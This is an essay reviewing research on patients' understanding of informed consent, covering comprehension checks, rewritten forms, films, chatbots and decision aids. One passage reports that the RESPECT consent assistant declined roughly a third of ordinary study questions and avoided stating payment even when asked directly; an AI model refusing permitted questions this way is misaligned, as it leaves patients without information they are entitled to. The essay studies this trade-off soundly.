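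Some researchers teach participants and then exclude those who still fail the comprehension check. In the trial protocol *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, anyone who fails the check three times is ineligible. Ahalt and colleagues also stopped after three attempts and excluded four of their 129 volunteers. Even if those four had known nothing, leaving them out would have raised the group's average score by only about 3 points. In studies like these, where 97% or 98% of people pass, exclusion explains very little of the apparent improvement. The rest may be because people learned, or because they remembered the answers long enough to pass.

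Ahalt and colleagues see excluding people who keep failing the check as a benefit in itself. The four people they turned away were ready to sign a form that experienced staff had read to them without hurrying, and an ordinary consent process would have enrolled them. This is the strongest practical argument for a check, because it doesn't require evidence that the check teaches people anything. It requires only that people who keep failing usually don't understand, which is more likely to be true after three failures with help than after one.

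The argument for retesting everyone else is weaker. Ahalt and colleagues write that repeated tests are critical to "solidifying important knowledge", but they don't report testing later what participants remembered, so their figures can't show that the knowledge lasted.

Exclusion has drawbacks too. It denies people a choice they may have been able to make, since some understand more than they can explain, and it can distort research. Ahalt and colleagues found that losing four people did not make their sample less representative by age, but might have left too few people with dementia in it. They suggest that if many people fail, researchers consider a different design, such as asking legally appointed representatives to consent.

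*Protocol for combined N-of-1 trials to assess cerebellar neurostimulation for movement disorders* describes a planned trial of brain stimulation for cerebral palsy in which staff ask a surrogate to consent for anyone who can't show understanding after several attempts. Some arrangement like this is essential in ordinary treatment, because a hospital can't refuse a patient a necessary operation just because they fail a test of understanding.

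The original method is still used. In a 2025 protocol, *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment*, staff combine it with a form written below a sixth-grade level, and people can consent in person, by phone or by video.

A fair trial of teach-to-goal has to include results from the people who fail the check. If researchers compare everyone who had standard consent with only those who passed, they will credit the teaching with improvements that came from leaving out the people who failed.

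### Better tests of understanding

Three changes would make a pass much more convincing: new questions, a delay, and a case that the person hasn't seen before.

Testing people with new questions prevents them from passing by remembering corrections. MedPath's *Testing a New Method to Improve Informed Consent in Prison Research* describes a randomized trial with this feature, planned by researchers in Geneva for 100 men serving sentences in two prisons. After standard consent, one group goes through teach-to-goal, in which the men give spoken summaries instead of taking a quiz, and an interviewer asks about anything they leave out. Both groups then take a separate test of 20 true/false statements. Tundra Space lists the trial under the same title, with a completion date of September 30, 2026.

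The main outcome in Geneva is the share of men who get all 20 statements right. In an earlier prison study, 5% of participants understood everything. If the standard group does equally badly, a trial of this size could reliably detect a rise to about 25%, but it could easily miss a smaller one. Luck can also affect this outcome, since a man who knows 18 answers and guesses the other two has a one in four chance of a perfect score. The men take the test immediately, so it won't measure how long they remember the information.

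Later tests have given mixed results. In the kidney transplant trial, the program's advantage over routine education fell from 22 points immediately afterward to about 10 at a later test. In the spinal surgery trial, the advantage was 23 points on admission to the hospital and still 21 points six months later. However, patients in that trial had received a corrected copy of a knowledge test, which would have made any repeated questions easier. A later test that reuses questions can show that people remember the answers, which is useful, but not that they understand them.

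A new case would test whether people can use what they have learned. The nurse could ask the woman with breast cancer, "Suppose your cousin has the same kind of cancer and has chosen a lumpectomy and radiation. Is she taking a bigger risk with her life than if she had a mastectomy?" To answer, the woman has to apply the fact about survival to someone else's decision, so repeating the nurse's earlier sentence isn't quite enough. For a drug trial, staff could describe a participant whose doctor is sure the new drug would suit her best, then ask who decides which drug she gets.

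The trials above mostly tested facts about the patient's own operation or study. Questions about new cases take more work to write and mark than a true/false quiz, and staff would need several versions of each to avoid repeating them. Such questions are also harder to follow. Someone who gets the question about the cousin wrong may understand the operations but have lost track of the story, so staff would need to ask her to explain her answer before deciding that she had failed.

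## Trials of shorter forms, films and chatbots

Teach-back and quizzes correct misunderstandings after an explanation. Researchers have also tried to improve the explanation itself by rewriting consent forms, adding films and, more recently, giving patients a chatbot that answers questions. If any of these worked well enough, fewer people would need correcting afterward.

### Most changes moved scores by only a few points

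Nishimura and colleagues reviewed 54 ways of improving consent to research, all tested in randomized trials published up to September 2010. They could pool the results of 22. The table shows their pooled effects alongside the changes in average knowledge scores in the individual comparisons they list.

| Method | Pooled standardized difference (95% confidence interval) | Comparisons with scores | Median gain in points | Gained 5 points or less | Gained more than 10 |
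|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten or redesigned forms | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) | 21 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| Longer discussions | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) | 6 | 10.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Films and computer presentations | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) | 15 | 4 | 11 | 1 |

In 27 of the 42 comparisons, the new method lowered the average or raised it by at most five points. The largest gain from a film or computer presentation, 17 points, is based on a single question about the purpose of the study.

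The pooled effect for rewritten forms is hard to reconcile with these scores. If scores spread as widely as in the breast surgery survey, a standardized difference of 1.73 would mean a gain of about 38 points, but the largest gain in the 21 comparisons was 22 points and the typical gain was 3. The pooled figure covers only 11 trials, and scores in some of them may have varied little, which would make the standardized difference larger. A mistake such as using standard errors, which are much smaller, in place of standard deviations would have the same effect. In either case, the point changes are a better guide to how much people learned.

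The figure for longer discussions is also doubtful, because Nishimura and colleagues give it as 0.53 in their abstract and 1.03 in their results. Their subgroup averages are all above 0.6, so 1.03 fits the data better.

The new forms did much better when people only imagined joining a study. The standardized difference was 2.23 in simulated settings and 0.57 in real ones, where the confidence interval (−0.06 to 1.19) included zero. In six of the seven comparisons that involved a real decision, the new form raised scores by three points or less. The seventh showed a gain of 17 points, but it tested a change in procedure that required new mothers to opt out of a study instead of opting in.

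One likely reason is that staff in real studies explain the form, so participants depend less on its wording. They can ask a nurse what "randomized" means, for example. The difference was 2.60 where neither group had a staff member present and 0.33 where both did.

Talking to people for longer looks more promising, although only six comparisons tested it. In a trial by Aaronson and colleagues with 230 cancer patients, adding a phone call from an oncology nurse raised the average score from 66 to 83, closing half the gap to a perfect score. In another, by Simes and colleagues, doctors followed a procedure meant to ensure that they disclosed everything, and scores rose from 62 to 74. That was the only trial in the review that reported worse enrollment. Some patients may have declined because they understood the study better or because the amount of detail put them off.

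### Why the shortest form did not win

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of one consent form. The original came from a Bristol Myers Squibb trial of a stroke-prevention drug. For the medium version, the researchers cut repetition, shortened the sentences, put the risks in tables and added a timeline of clinic visits. A health-literacy firm then simplified the wording further, for example by replacing "reimbursed" with "getting paid back." The researchers based the short version on a two-page summary that the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2024.

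The 334 participants were American adults who imagined they were patients considering the trial. Each read one version online, with a timer on every page and no way to turn back, and then answered 14 questions from memory.

| | Original | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
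| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly about randomization | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Wanted more on study procedures | 2.9% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

The average score with the medium form was about 40% of the way from the original form's average to a perfect score. The short form did not improve on the original by more than chance could explain.

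Both shorter versions used plain language, so the difference between them probably comes from what they covered. People who read the short form did almost as well on randomization and the most common risk, and chance could explain the small gaps. They did significantly worse on three other questions. The questions also covered practical matters, such as the study's tests and length, and readers can't recall details that a summary left out or barely mentioned. More short-form readers also wanted further information about the procedures.

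The ranking therefore depends partly on the test questions. The short and medium forms might have scored the same on a test that covered only the facts most likely to change someone's mind. But a person who doesn't know how many clinic visits she has agreed to could reasonably say that nobody told her what she was signing.

The original form was the most complete of the three, yet fewer than a third of its readers knew the most common risk. Emanuel and colleagues changed the length, wording and layout together, so the trial can't show which of these mattered most.

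About 95% of participants felt well informed, with little difference between the forms (p = 0.52), even though readers of the original form missed a third of the questions. A sponsor who asked people only whether they felt informed would not have detected this problem.

The gain would probably be smaller in a real study. These volunteers had no decision to make and nobody to ask, and rewritten forms did best under those conditions in the review by Nishimura and colleagues. The comparison was still cleaner than most, because ethics boards often insist on their own standard paragraphs, which leaves different hospitals testing different forms. A more serious concern is that, by Emanuel and colleagues' own account, the medium form did not raise comprehension among less educated and minority participants, although simpler language should help weak readers most.

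### Films and the people who agree

Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, tested films on people deciding whether to join a real study of obesity and heart disease. They invited patients of the Duke University Health System, and 1,535 people began the online consent process. One group saw only the 11-page text. The other three groups also got a film of about 13 and a half minutes. All three films used the same script, which was presented by a doctor in one, an actor playing a patient in another and an animation in the third.

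| | Text only | With doctor film | With patient film | With animation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consented | 58.2% | 62.4% | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Got at least 5 of 7 questions right, among those who consented | 87.3% | 85.9% | 87.2% | 83.9% |

The films made no clear difference to consent (p = 0.07) or comprehension, as both differences could be due to chance. Gouda and colleagues suggest that 13 minutes may have been too long and that shorter segments might hold people's attention better.

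Overall, 86% of those who consented reached the pass mark, so there may have been a ceiling effect, with little room for a film to raise the pass rate. The ceiling is partly due to the pass mark, because someone who moved from five right answers to seven would have learned something without changing the pass rate. The questions also covered general features of research consent, such as the right to withdraw, which some people may have known before they read anything.

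A ceiling doesn't fully explain the result, though. If the seven questions were equally hard and a person's answers were independent of one another, a pass rate of 87% would correspond to an average score of about 81. Raising that average to 86 would lift the pass rate to about 94%:

0.86⁷ + 7 × 0.86⁶ × 0.14 + 21 × 0.86⁵ × 0.14² ≈ 0.94

The confidence intervals have upper limits of about 93% for the doctor and patient films and about 91% for the animation. On this rough model, the trial is fairly good evidence against a gain of five points or more. It doesn't rule out a smaller gain, and the median gain in the older trials was only four points.

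A harder problem is that only people who consented took the test, so 647 of the 1,535 never did, and the pass rate depends partly on who consented. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people who read the text agree to join, and 52 of those 60 pass (87%). If a film makes the study clearer to the eight who would have failed, and they decide not to join, the pass rate rises to 52 out of 52. If the film instead attracts eight extra people who don't understand the study, the rate falls to 52 out of 68 (76%), even though nobody understands less than before.

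The pass rate therefore depends on both what a film teaches and whom it persuades. A test given only to those who agree leaves out the people who understand a proposal and refuse it, and they are the clearest sign that approval is meaningful. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing everyone just before they decide.

Results pooled across several trials are more favorable to films. *ENHANCING INFORMED CONSENT*, a conference abstract by Jamal, Samnani and colleagues (2026), pooled nine studies that compared video or computer-based consent with conventional methods. The odds ratio for patient knowledge was 2.21 (95% confidence interval 1.72 to 2.84). Odds are the number of people who succeed for each one who fails, so a ratio of 2.21 would raise a success rate of 50% to about 69%. Patients were also less anxious (odds ratio 0.59, interval 0.42 to 0.85). Jamal and colleagues conclude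 that satisfaction improved too, but the interval for that result (0.87 to 2.10) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The knowledge result is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. I² was 87%, so results varied widely between studies, and the interval may come from a model that assumes a single true effect. Many of the studies also had weaknesses in blinding and in concealing from staff which group the next patient would join.

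Results for films probably differ partly because of what patients would otherwise have received. Gouda and colleagues added a film to a complete text that people could read at home. *Animation-supported consent for urgent angiography and angioplasty*, by contrast, describes patients being transferred from nine British district hospitals to a heart center for an urgent procedure. Only 7 of 100 patients reported understanding the risks before the hospitals introduced short animations in several languages, compared with 61 of 100 afterward. The study compared patients from two periods and relied on what they reported, so it overstates what the animations taught if patients merely felt better informed. Still, there was far more room for improvement than at Duke.

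Having to respond may matter more for understanding than whether people watch or read. Gouda and colleagues describe a trial by Simon and colleagues of consent to a biobank, a store of tissue samples for research. Some people got a multimedia presentation and others a face-to-face explanation, and half of each group also answered 13 questions along the way. The multimedia presentation and the questions each improved understanding independently. A chatbot could combine the two, because it can present information at any hour and respond to what the patient says.

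### Patients who ask a chatbot

Computers were explaining consent forms before modern AI. In a 2009 trial by Bickmore and colleagues, which Nishimura and colleagues include, an animated character took people through a form. Those people averaged 42 on the test, and those who had a human guide averaged 39. The comparison involved only 18 people, so it shows little except that using an animated character was workable.

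Today's chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that generate text and can answer questions in ordinary language. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI in consent from 2020 to 2025. In 28 of them, researchers assessed answers or documents that a model had written, usually by asking doctors to rate them or by applying a readability formula. Only five examined the use of AI in the consent process itself, and three of those were randomized trials of ChatGPT.

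Aydin and colleagues (2023) ran the trial most relevant to understanding. Turkish patients about to have coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, either went through the usual consent process with a doctor or put their questions to GPT-3. Those who used GPT-3 understood the risks significantly better (p < 0.001), though the p-value doesn't give the size of the difference. Satisfaction was about the same in both groups (p = 0.58). Gan and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese patients who used ChatGPT before a knee replacement were less anxious and more satisfied, but neither result shows that they knew more.

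*Real-world utility of ChatGPT in pre-vasectomy counselling, a safe and efficient practice* (Chung, Sidhom and colleagues, 2025) studied men considering a vasectomy, some of whom talked to ChatGPT before the usual appointment. Clinicians rated the ChatGPT group's understanding at 8.8 on average, compared with 6.7 for the other men (p = 0.047). The ChatGPT group's appointments lasted 7.7 minutes, compared with 10.6 for the others.

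That is the clinicians' impression of the men's understanding, and it can be wrong. A man who arrives with good questions may seem well informed even if he doesn't know how often the operation fails. The appointments were shorter, but their length doesn't include the time the men spent using ChatGPT. It is also unclear whether the trial was randomized. Urology Times (2025) reports that the researchers assigned the men at random, but Veeva's *Utility of ChatGPT in Pre-Vasectomy Counselling in an Office-Based Setting*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 40 participants and a non-randomized design. If the men chose their own group, the more curious ones may have chosen ChatGPT.

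Language models can also write consent forms. AuntMinnieEurope's *ChatGPT-generated consent forms prove value* reports a study by Koç and colleagues that tested forms for two procedures in interventional radiology, where doctors use imaging to guide treatment inside the body. Patients who read ChatGPT's forms averaged 82.9% on a comprehension test, compared with 77.3% for the standard forms (p = 0.04). This 5.6-point gain closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, which is close to the average for decision aids. Less educated patients gained the most. The difference was about the same size for each procedure separately, but could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

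Reviewers disagree about how much evidence there is. In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) write that direct evidence on AI in consent is limited to simulations and document analyses. They overlook the trials by Aydin, Chung and Gan, but they are right that the evidence is thin, since only Aydin's trial appears to have tested what patients knew.

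They also describe a British experiment that shows the risk of relying on patients' opinions. People read an account of a consent conversation and judged it. When the explanation came from an AI system, 59.5% were satisfied, compared with more than 93% when the same words appeared to come from a junior doctor or a surgeon. The difference therefore reflects how people felt about who was explaining.

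Newer trials have mostly aimed at other outcomes:

- The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* covers a randomized trial with 268 men awaiting prostate surgery. Communication with the help of AI reduced their anxiety and saved clinicians work.
- *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation* is a randomized trial in which patients used GPT-4o before their appointment, after it or not at all. Its main interest is decisional conflict rather than knowledge.
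- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) ran through the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. It compares two purpose-built assistants with a chatbot that has only minimal instructions. Since everyone used some kind of AI, the trial can show whether careful design helps but not whether patients are better off than with a leaflet.

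The trials that measured patients' knowledge used models several generations behind those available in late 2026. Newer models should make fewer factual mistakes, so a chatbot's explanation can now be more accurate than the older results suggest. Those results may be a better guide to how much patients take in, since accurate information doesn't ensure understanding. In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, the original form was accurate and complete, but its readers still missed a third of the questions.

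### Simpler wording and weaker warnings

By default, the older models wrote text that many patients would struggle to read. Brock, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Consent Aid for Carpal Tunnel Release*, compared ChatGPT's information about a hand operation with a professional leaflet. Raters scored ChatGPT's text higher for quality (71 out of 80, against 62 for the leaflet), but it required a 12th-grade reading level and the leaflet a 7th-grade one. Dababneh and colleagues swap the two reading levels and count the study as an improvement in readability, so their summary overstates how much AI simplifies documents.

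Chatbots can usually simplify their text when asked. In a study by Shah and colleagues, covered in the same review, ChatGPT's answers fell from a 12th-grade reading level to between 7th and 8th grade on request, and their rated quality stayed high. It is harder to determine whether a simplified text still gives patients the information they need.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined this with consent forms for liver surgery from seven South Korean hospitals. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite each form so that a seventh-grader could follow it, while keeping all essential information. The average sentence shrank from 15 words to 9, and the share of difficult words fell from 77% to 49%.

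Liver surgeons then rated the original and rewritten forms without knowing which was which. Their average rating for the description of risks fell from 2.29 to 1.92, and it fell for six of the seven hospitals. This drop was not quite significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.06), but it was in a model that allowed for differences between hospitals and raters (p = 0.01). The rating for benefits changed little (2.14 to 2.07). The surgeons' overall impression was also worse for the rewritten forms.

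GPT-4o generally kept the list of possible complications but often dropped details such as how severe liver failure can be, what it leads to and how doctors treat it. A patient could read the simplified form, learn that liver failure is a possible complication and pass a quiz question about it without realizing how serious it is. Because the forms still described the benefits in full, the rewriting may also have unintentionally tilted them toward surgery.

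The study doesn't show that patients would be worse informed, because no patients took part, as few as two surgeons rated each form, and some surgeons simply found the new text less professional. Patients also gain little from a detailed warning they can't follow. In the stroke-drug trial, simpler wording and tables more than doubled the share of readers who knew the main risk. But people had edited that form, with help from plain-language specialists, and an ethics board had reviewed it. The Korean forms show why someone should compare a simplified text with the original, risk by risk, before patients see it.

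### Questions a chatbot should not answer

A consent chatbot has to avoid swaying patients as well as answer accurately. A patient may ask, "Would you join if you were me?" or "I'll be fine, won't I?" A confident reply to either could push her toward signing.

Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, built a consent assistant for research studies that tries to avoid this. It first checks whether a question is within its scope and refuses to answer if not. Otherwise it searches a set of approved questions and answers and writes a reply from what it finds. The researchers tested it on 100 questions it should refuse (misleading, ambiguous, ethically inappropriate or off-topic) and 36 ordinary questions about a study. They compared it with GPT-4 given only the consent form.

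| | RESPECT | GPT-4 with the consent form |
|---|---|---|
| Refused questions it should refuse | 97% | 90% |
| Answered questions it should answer | 69% | 100% |

RESPECT gave an improper answer about a third as often as GPT-4, but it declined to answer roughly 11 of the 36 people's ordinary questions, counting one question per person. It also avoided stating the exact payment for taking part, even when asked directly. When the researchers reworded the ordinary questions and added spelling mistakes, RESPECT scored 0.71 out of 1 and GPT-4 scored 0.90 on an automated comparison with the correct answers.

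Whether that trade is worth making depends on the stakes. The documents came from a low-risk study, where refusing to answer a fair question probably does more harm than an occasional overconfident reply. In a cancer trial, a false reassurance could do far more harm. Giorgi and colleagues therefore let teams set how readily the system refuses.

Five members of the research staff rated the answers and found them mostly accurate, with averages from 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5 by topic. They already knew the study, so their ratings can't show whether a newcomer would understand it. Giorgi and colleagues cite work by Bean and colleagues in which models did well on medical tasks when working alone, but members of the public who used them did not make better decisions.

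### Chatbots rarely check what the patient understood

Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, asked four chatbots, as a patient might, for all the information needed to consent to each of six cancer operations. Each prompt named the cancer and the operation. Only one of the 24 answers, from ChatGPT, included anything like a check on understanding, and it was just an offer to help the user make sense of a pathology result.

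Surgeons rated the answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, highest, with an average of 72 out of 80. Grok averaged 63, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek each averaged about 48. Much of Gemini's lead comes from three items about sources, on which it scored 13 points and ChatGPT none. Without those items, Grok would score slightly higher than Gemini. Some answers also contained mistakes that a patient would be unlikely to catch. For instance, Grok mentioned a "rectal feeding tube" after surgery on the esophagus, but surgeons feed these patients through the nose or directly into the bowel.

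The test was a little unfair to the chatbots because each received only one request for information, with no follow-up. A hospital could instruct its own chatbot to ask patients to explain each point back. It could also have the model write quiz questions, which would make it easier to give patients new ones on each attempt. According to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions about cancer trials whose answers matched human annotators' more than 85% of the time. That is useful for a first draft, but if the model's answer differed from the annotators' on even one question in ten, patients could be marked wrong for correct answers.

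Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose splitting the consent process between a doctor and a chatbot. The doctor first talks with the patient about her goals. The patient then discusses the treatment with the chatbot at home, for as long as she likes, and asks questions she might think too trivial to put to a surgeon. The chatbot sends the doctor a report on what she asked and what she seems not to have understood. The doctor goes over those points with her and decides whether her consent is sound.

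This would let the doctor spend limited time on actual misunderstandings, where teach-back seems to help most. The support for it is an argument rather than trial evidence, and it depends on the chatbot detecting when a patient is confused. A fair trial would compare the chatbot's report with a separate test of the patient's understanding, because a chatbot that explained a risk badly might also fail to detect that the patient had not understood it.

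## Surveys and clinic studies of what people still misunderstand

Most of the trials so far measured how much a tool improves understanding when researchers make sure people use it. In an ordinary hospital, a busy nurse may forget to offer a leaflet, and a worried patient may never open it. Surveys of people who have recently consented, and studies of tools in everyday use, give a better idea of what people understand in practice.

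### Which parts of consent people miss

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of patients, or parents of patients, invited to join clinical trials. It left out studies that tested ways of improving consent, so its results describe normal practice up to 2013.

| What people had to understand | Share who understood it (95% confidence interval) |
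|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% (70.6 to 80.3) |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% (68.8 to 79.8) |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% (67.9 to 80.5) |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% (65.0 to 81.3) |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% (63.5 to 75.1) |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% (57.4 to 75.4) |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% (55.3 to 75.7) |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% (53.7 to 73.4) |
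| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% (45.5 to 77.5) |
| The treatment might not work | 62.4% (50.1 to 73.2) |
| At least one risk, which they had to name | 54.9% (43.3 to 65.0) |
| Placebo | 53.3% (38.4 to 67.6) |
| Randomization | 52.1% (41.3 to 62.7) |

Each figure covers one element, so the share of people who understood everything can't be higher than the lowest figure. If 76 of 100 people know they can withdraw and 52 understand randomization, as few as 28 may understand both.

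More people seemed to understand the risks (67%) than could name one (55%), probably in part because recalling a risk is harder than recognizing one. Tam and colleagues found that people did worse on open questions than on closed ones about a study's purpose, its voluntary nature and the right to withdraw.

Understanding of these elements did not improve over 30 years. Tam and colleagues offer four possible reasons: people may have reached the most they can understand, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have been too weak to detect progress. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the trials in which longer discussions or corrected quizzes raised scores well above those from ordinary consent.

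*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) used stricter inclusion criteria and covered only 14 studies, all of which tested knowledge with a questionnaire that readers could inspect. The share of people who understood randomization ranged from 10% in one study to 96% in a subgroup of another. For placebo, the paper reports a range of 13% to 97%, but the highest figure in its table is 87%.

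The studies conclude that comprehension is low. Their results vary widely and depend heavily on who took the test and which questions it included, so no single percentage describes how well people understand consent.

Newer surveys have found similar gaps in understanding. Brandberg, Akre and Bergenmar (2025), in *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, questioned 80 Swedish men whose doctors had invited them to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. More than 80% understood randomization, but only 12% answered correctly about whether the trial carried additional risks or discomfort. That question may have suited this trial poorly, because both are familiar cancer treatments and a patient could reasonably doubt that joining added any risk. Even so, fewer than 40% knew that the trial's treatments were unproven.

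Better materials can raise the total score while leaving these topics hard to understand. Fons-Martinez, Murciano-Gamborino and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Informed Consent/Assent in Clinical Trials Among Pregnant Women, Minors, and Adults*, tested web pages, videos and infographics about imaginary vaccine trials on 1,757 people in Spain, Britain and Romania. Members of the public had helped design these materials. Pregnant women, minors and adults had average scores between 82 and 85 out of 100, but all three groups still had difficulty with randomization and placebo.

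Those scores also somewhat overstate understanding. Participants could look back at the materials while they answered, and adults earned half a point for each "don't know", so an adult who knew nothing could score 50. But some questions were negatively worded, which may have led people who understood the idea to answer incorrectly.

People can also miss points that most participants elsewhere understand. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* describes a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia in which 75% of participants could identify the benefits of taking part, but only 27% knew they could withdraw and 26% knew the purpose was research.

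### Why some ideas are so hard to explain

Patients expect a doctor to choose the treatment that suits them best, but randomized trials assign treatment by chance. That expectation leads to what ethicists call the therapeutic misconception, which *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* defines as the tendency to confuse research with ordinary care and to assume that treatment in a trial will follow the patient's own needs. The misconception often persists after people have received detailed information.

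Some people misunderstand how trials assign treatments. *Could the Decision of Trial Participation Precede the Informed Consent Process?* reports on a child drug trial in Burkina Faso. Staff had explained randomization, but only 41 of 162 respondents remembered that the children did not all get the same medicine, and some of those 41 thought that staff had matched the medicine to each child's constitution or illness. In *Intramedullary nails versus distal locking plates for fracture of the distal femur*, a British trial of operations for broken thighs, one patient said of the surgeons that "they decided what they thought was best". *Optimising recruitment to a late-phase tuberculosis clinical trial* reports that some tuberculosis patients in Uzbekistan believed that bribes decided who got which treatment, while others attributed it to God's will.

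These people had their own explanation for why they got one treatment and not the other. A sentence about a computer choosing at random has to replace that explanation, which is harder than giving one to someone who has none.

Some people understand random assignment but still expect to get the treatment that is best for them. In *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents*, a study of a hypothetical HIV prevention trial, adolescents understood random assignment well enough to refuse to take part if they didn't want to risk getting the pill, or the injection. Yet over half assumed the investigator would assign them to whichever was better for their health. The study recommends discussing how research differs from personal medical care, instead of only comparing random assignment to a coin toss.

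The concept of a placebo is hard to understand partly because it depends on several other ideas. To see why a trial would give some people a pill with no active ingredient, a patient needs to know that the trial is comparing two groups and that some people get better without treatment. Patients also have to combine probabilities with other facts, as in the mammogram example, to learn what they want to know.

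*Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* offers some support for this explanation. People in the study answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, but only about 35% correctly answered the one question that required an inference. Watching a video instead of reading a form made no difference. A single question is weak evidence, since it may just have been hard.

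People understand their right to refuse better than the consequences of refusing. In Tam and colleagues' results, 76% knew they could withdraw, but 64% knew they could get other treatment if they did. In a Malian vaccine trial that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, 44% knew the consequences of withdrawing. In an American arthritis trial, 10% thought their own doctor would mind if they dropped out.

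A consent form can state the right to refuse in one sentence, but a patient has to judge the consequences of refusing from how much she trusts her doctor and what else the hospital offers. This matters for meaningful approval, because someone who believes that refusing will lose her the doctor's goodwill, or leave her with no treatment, may sign a proposal she thinks is bad.

Repeating information can help people understand even the hardest ideas. In interviews for *Understanding trial designs and acceptability of participation in an HIV vaccine trial*, African participants at first understood little about randomization, placebo and double-blinding, but could describe them more accurately after staff repeated the information sessions.

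Attempts to find better wording have been less successful. In *Trial participants' self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets*, Shiely, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found that people sometimes said they understood a phrase well but still disliked it, especially if it mentioned gambling or luck. In *Patient understanding and acceptability of an early lung cancer diagnosis trial*, most of the participants interviewed did not understand randomization, even though patients and members of the public had helped design the materials.

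### A decision aid in ten ordinary clinics

Explanations also fail when people never see them. In *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge*, Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues (2026) tested a decision aid in ten American clinics that treat many disadvantaged patients. The aid, a website, compared mastectomy with breast-conserving surgery, using text at an eighth-grade reading level and videos of patients' situations. According to *Providing information to prepare breast cancer patients for their surgical consultation*, clinic staff usually offered it by telephone, then emailed a link before the woman saw her surgeon.

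The trial used a stepped-wedge design, like the Australian telephone trial of teach-back. All ten clinics began with usual care and switched to offering the aid at randomly chosen times. If one clinic switched in the second period and another in the sixth, researchers could compare the two in between, when only the first offered the aid. They could also compare each clinic with its own earlier results.

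This design suits a tool that every clinic wants, because no clinic has to go without it. Its weakness is that women who are offered the aid tend to be treated later in the trial than the others, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the aid. The trial ran from June 2019 to December 2021, and the pandemic closed enrollment partway through. Schumacher and colleagues adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully remove the effect of such a large disruption.

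| | Usual care | Decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 264 | 309 |
| Looked at information before the visit | 58% (any information) | 44% (the aid) |
| Felt informed before the visit (0 to 10) | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Knowledge score after the visit | 66.1% | 69.6% |
| Got all five knowledge questions right | 15.4% | 18.4% |

The adjusted difference in knowledge was 2.7 points (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 11.0). The trial therefore did not show an effect on knowledge, but it does not rule out a gain almost as large as the Cochrane average. Women in the decision aid group felt better informed, by an adjusted 1.4 points out of 10 (0.2 to 2.5).

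The women rated how informed they felt before they saw the surgeon, but took the knowledge test afterward. The aid may have taught them something that the surgeon then explained to everyone, which would have closed the gap in knowledge before the test. Testing their knowledge in the waiting room would have shown whether the aid taught them anything or only made them more confident.

Low uptake is another possible explanation. Earlier studies of breast surgery aids found larger gains when nearly everyone used them:

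- In a pilot trial by the same team, 85% of women reviewed the aid. The group offered it averaged 80% on the test, and the comparison group averaged 66%.
- Belkora and colleagues tested only women who had reviewed an aid. Their scores rose from 51% to 74%, though the study had no comparison group.
- Hawley and colleagues enrolled women only after they had logged in to the website. In the group with the full aid, 61% scored above 80% on the test, compared with 42.5% of the others. *The Implementation of Shared Decision-Making Using Patient Decision Aid Tools* adds that the others had a static version of the same site, so this was a demanding comparison.

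The pilot trial gives a rough idea of how much low uptake could matter. If the aid helped only the women who looked at it, the average gain for the whole group would be the share who looked multiplied by the gain among those women. A 14-point gain with 85% uptake implies about 16.5 points for each woman who looked. With 44% uptake, the group's gain would be:

0.44 × 16.5 ≈ 7 points

The confidence interval includes both 7 and 0. The result could therefore be disappointing mostly because the aid didn't reach women, but the aid may also have taught less than it did in the pilot. Women who had looked at some information scored 5.7 points higher than those who had not (1.9 to 9.6). But these groups weren't randomly assigned, and women who read before an appointment may know more anyway.

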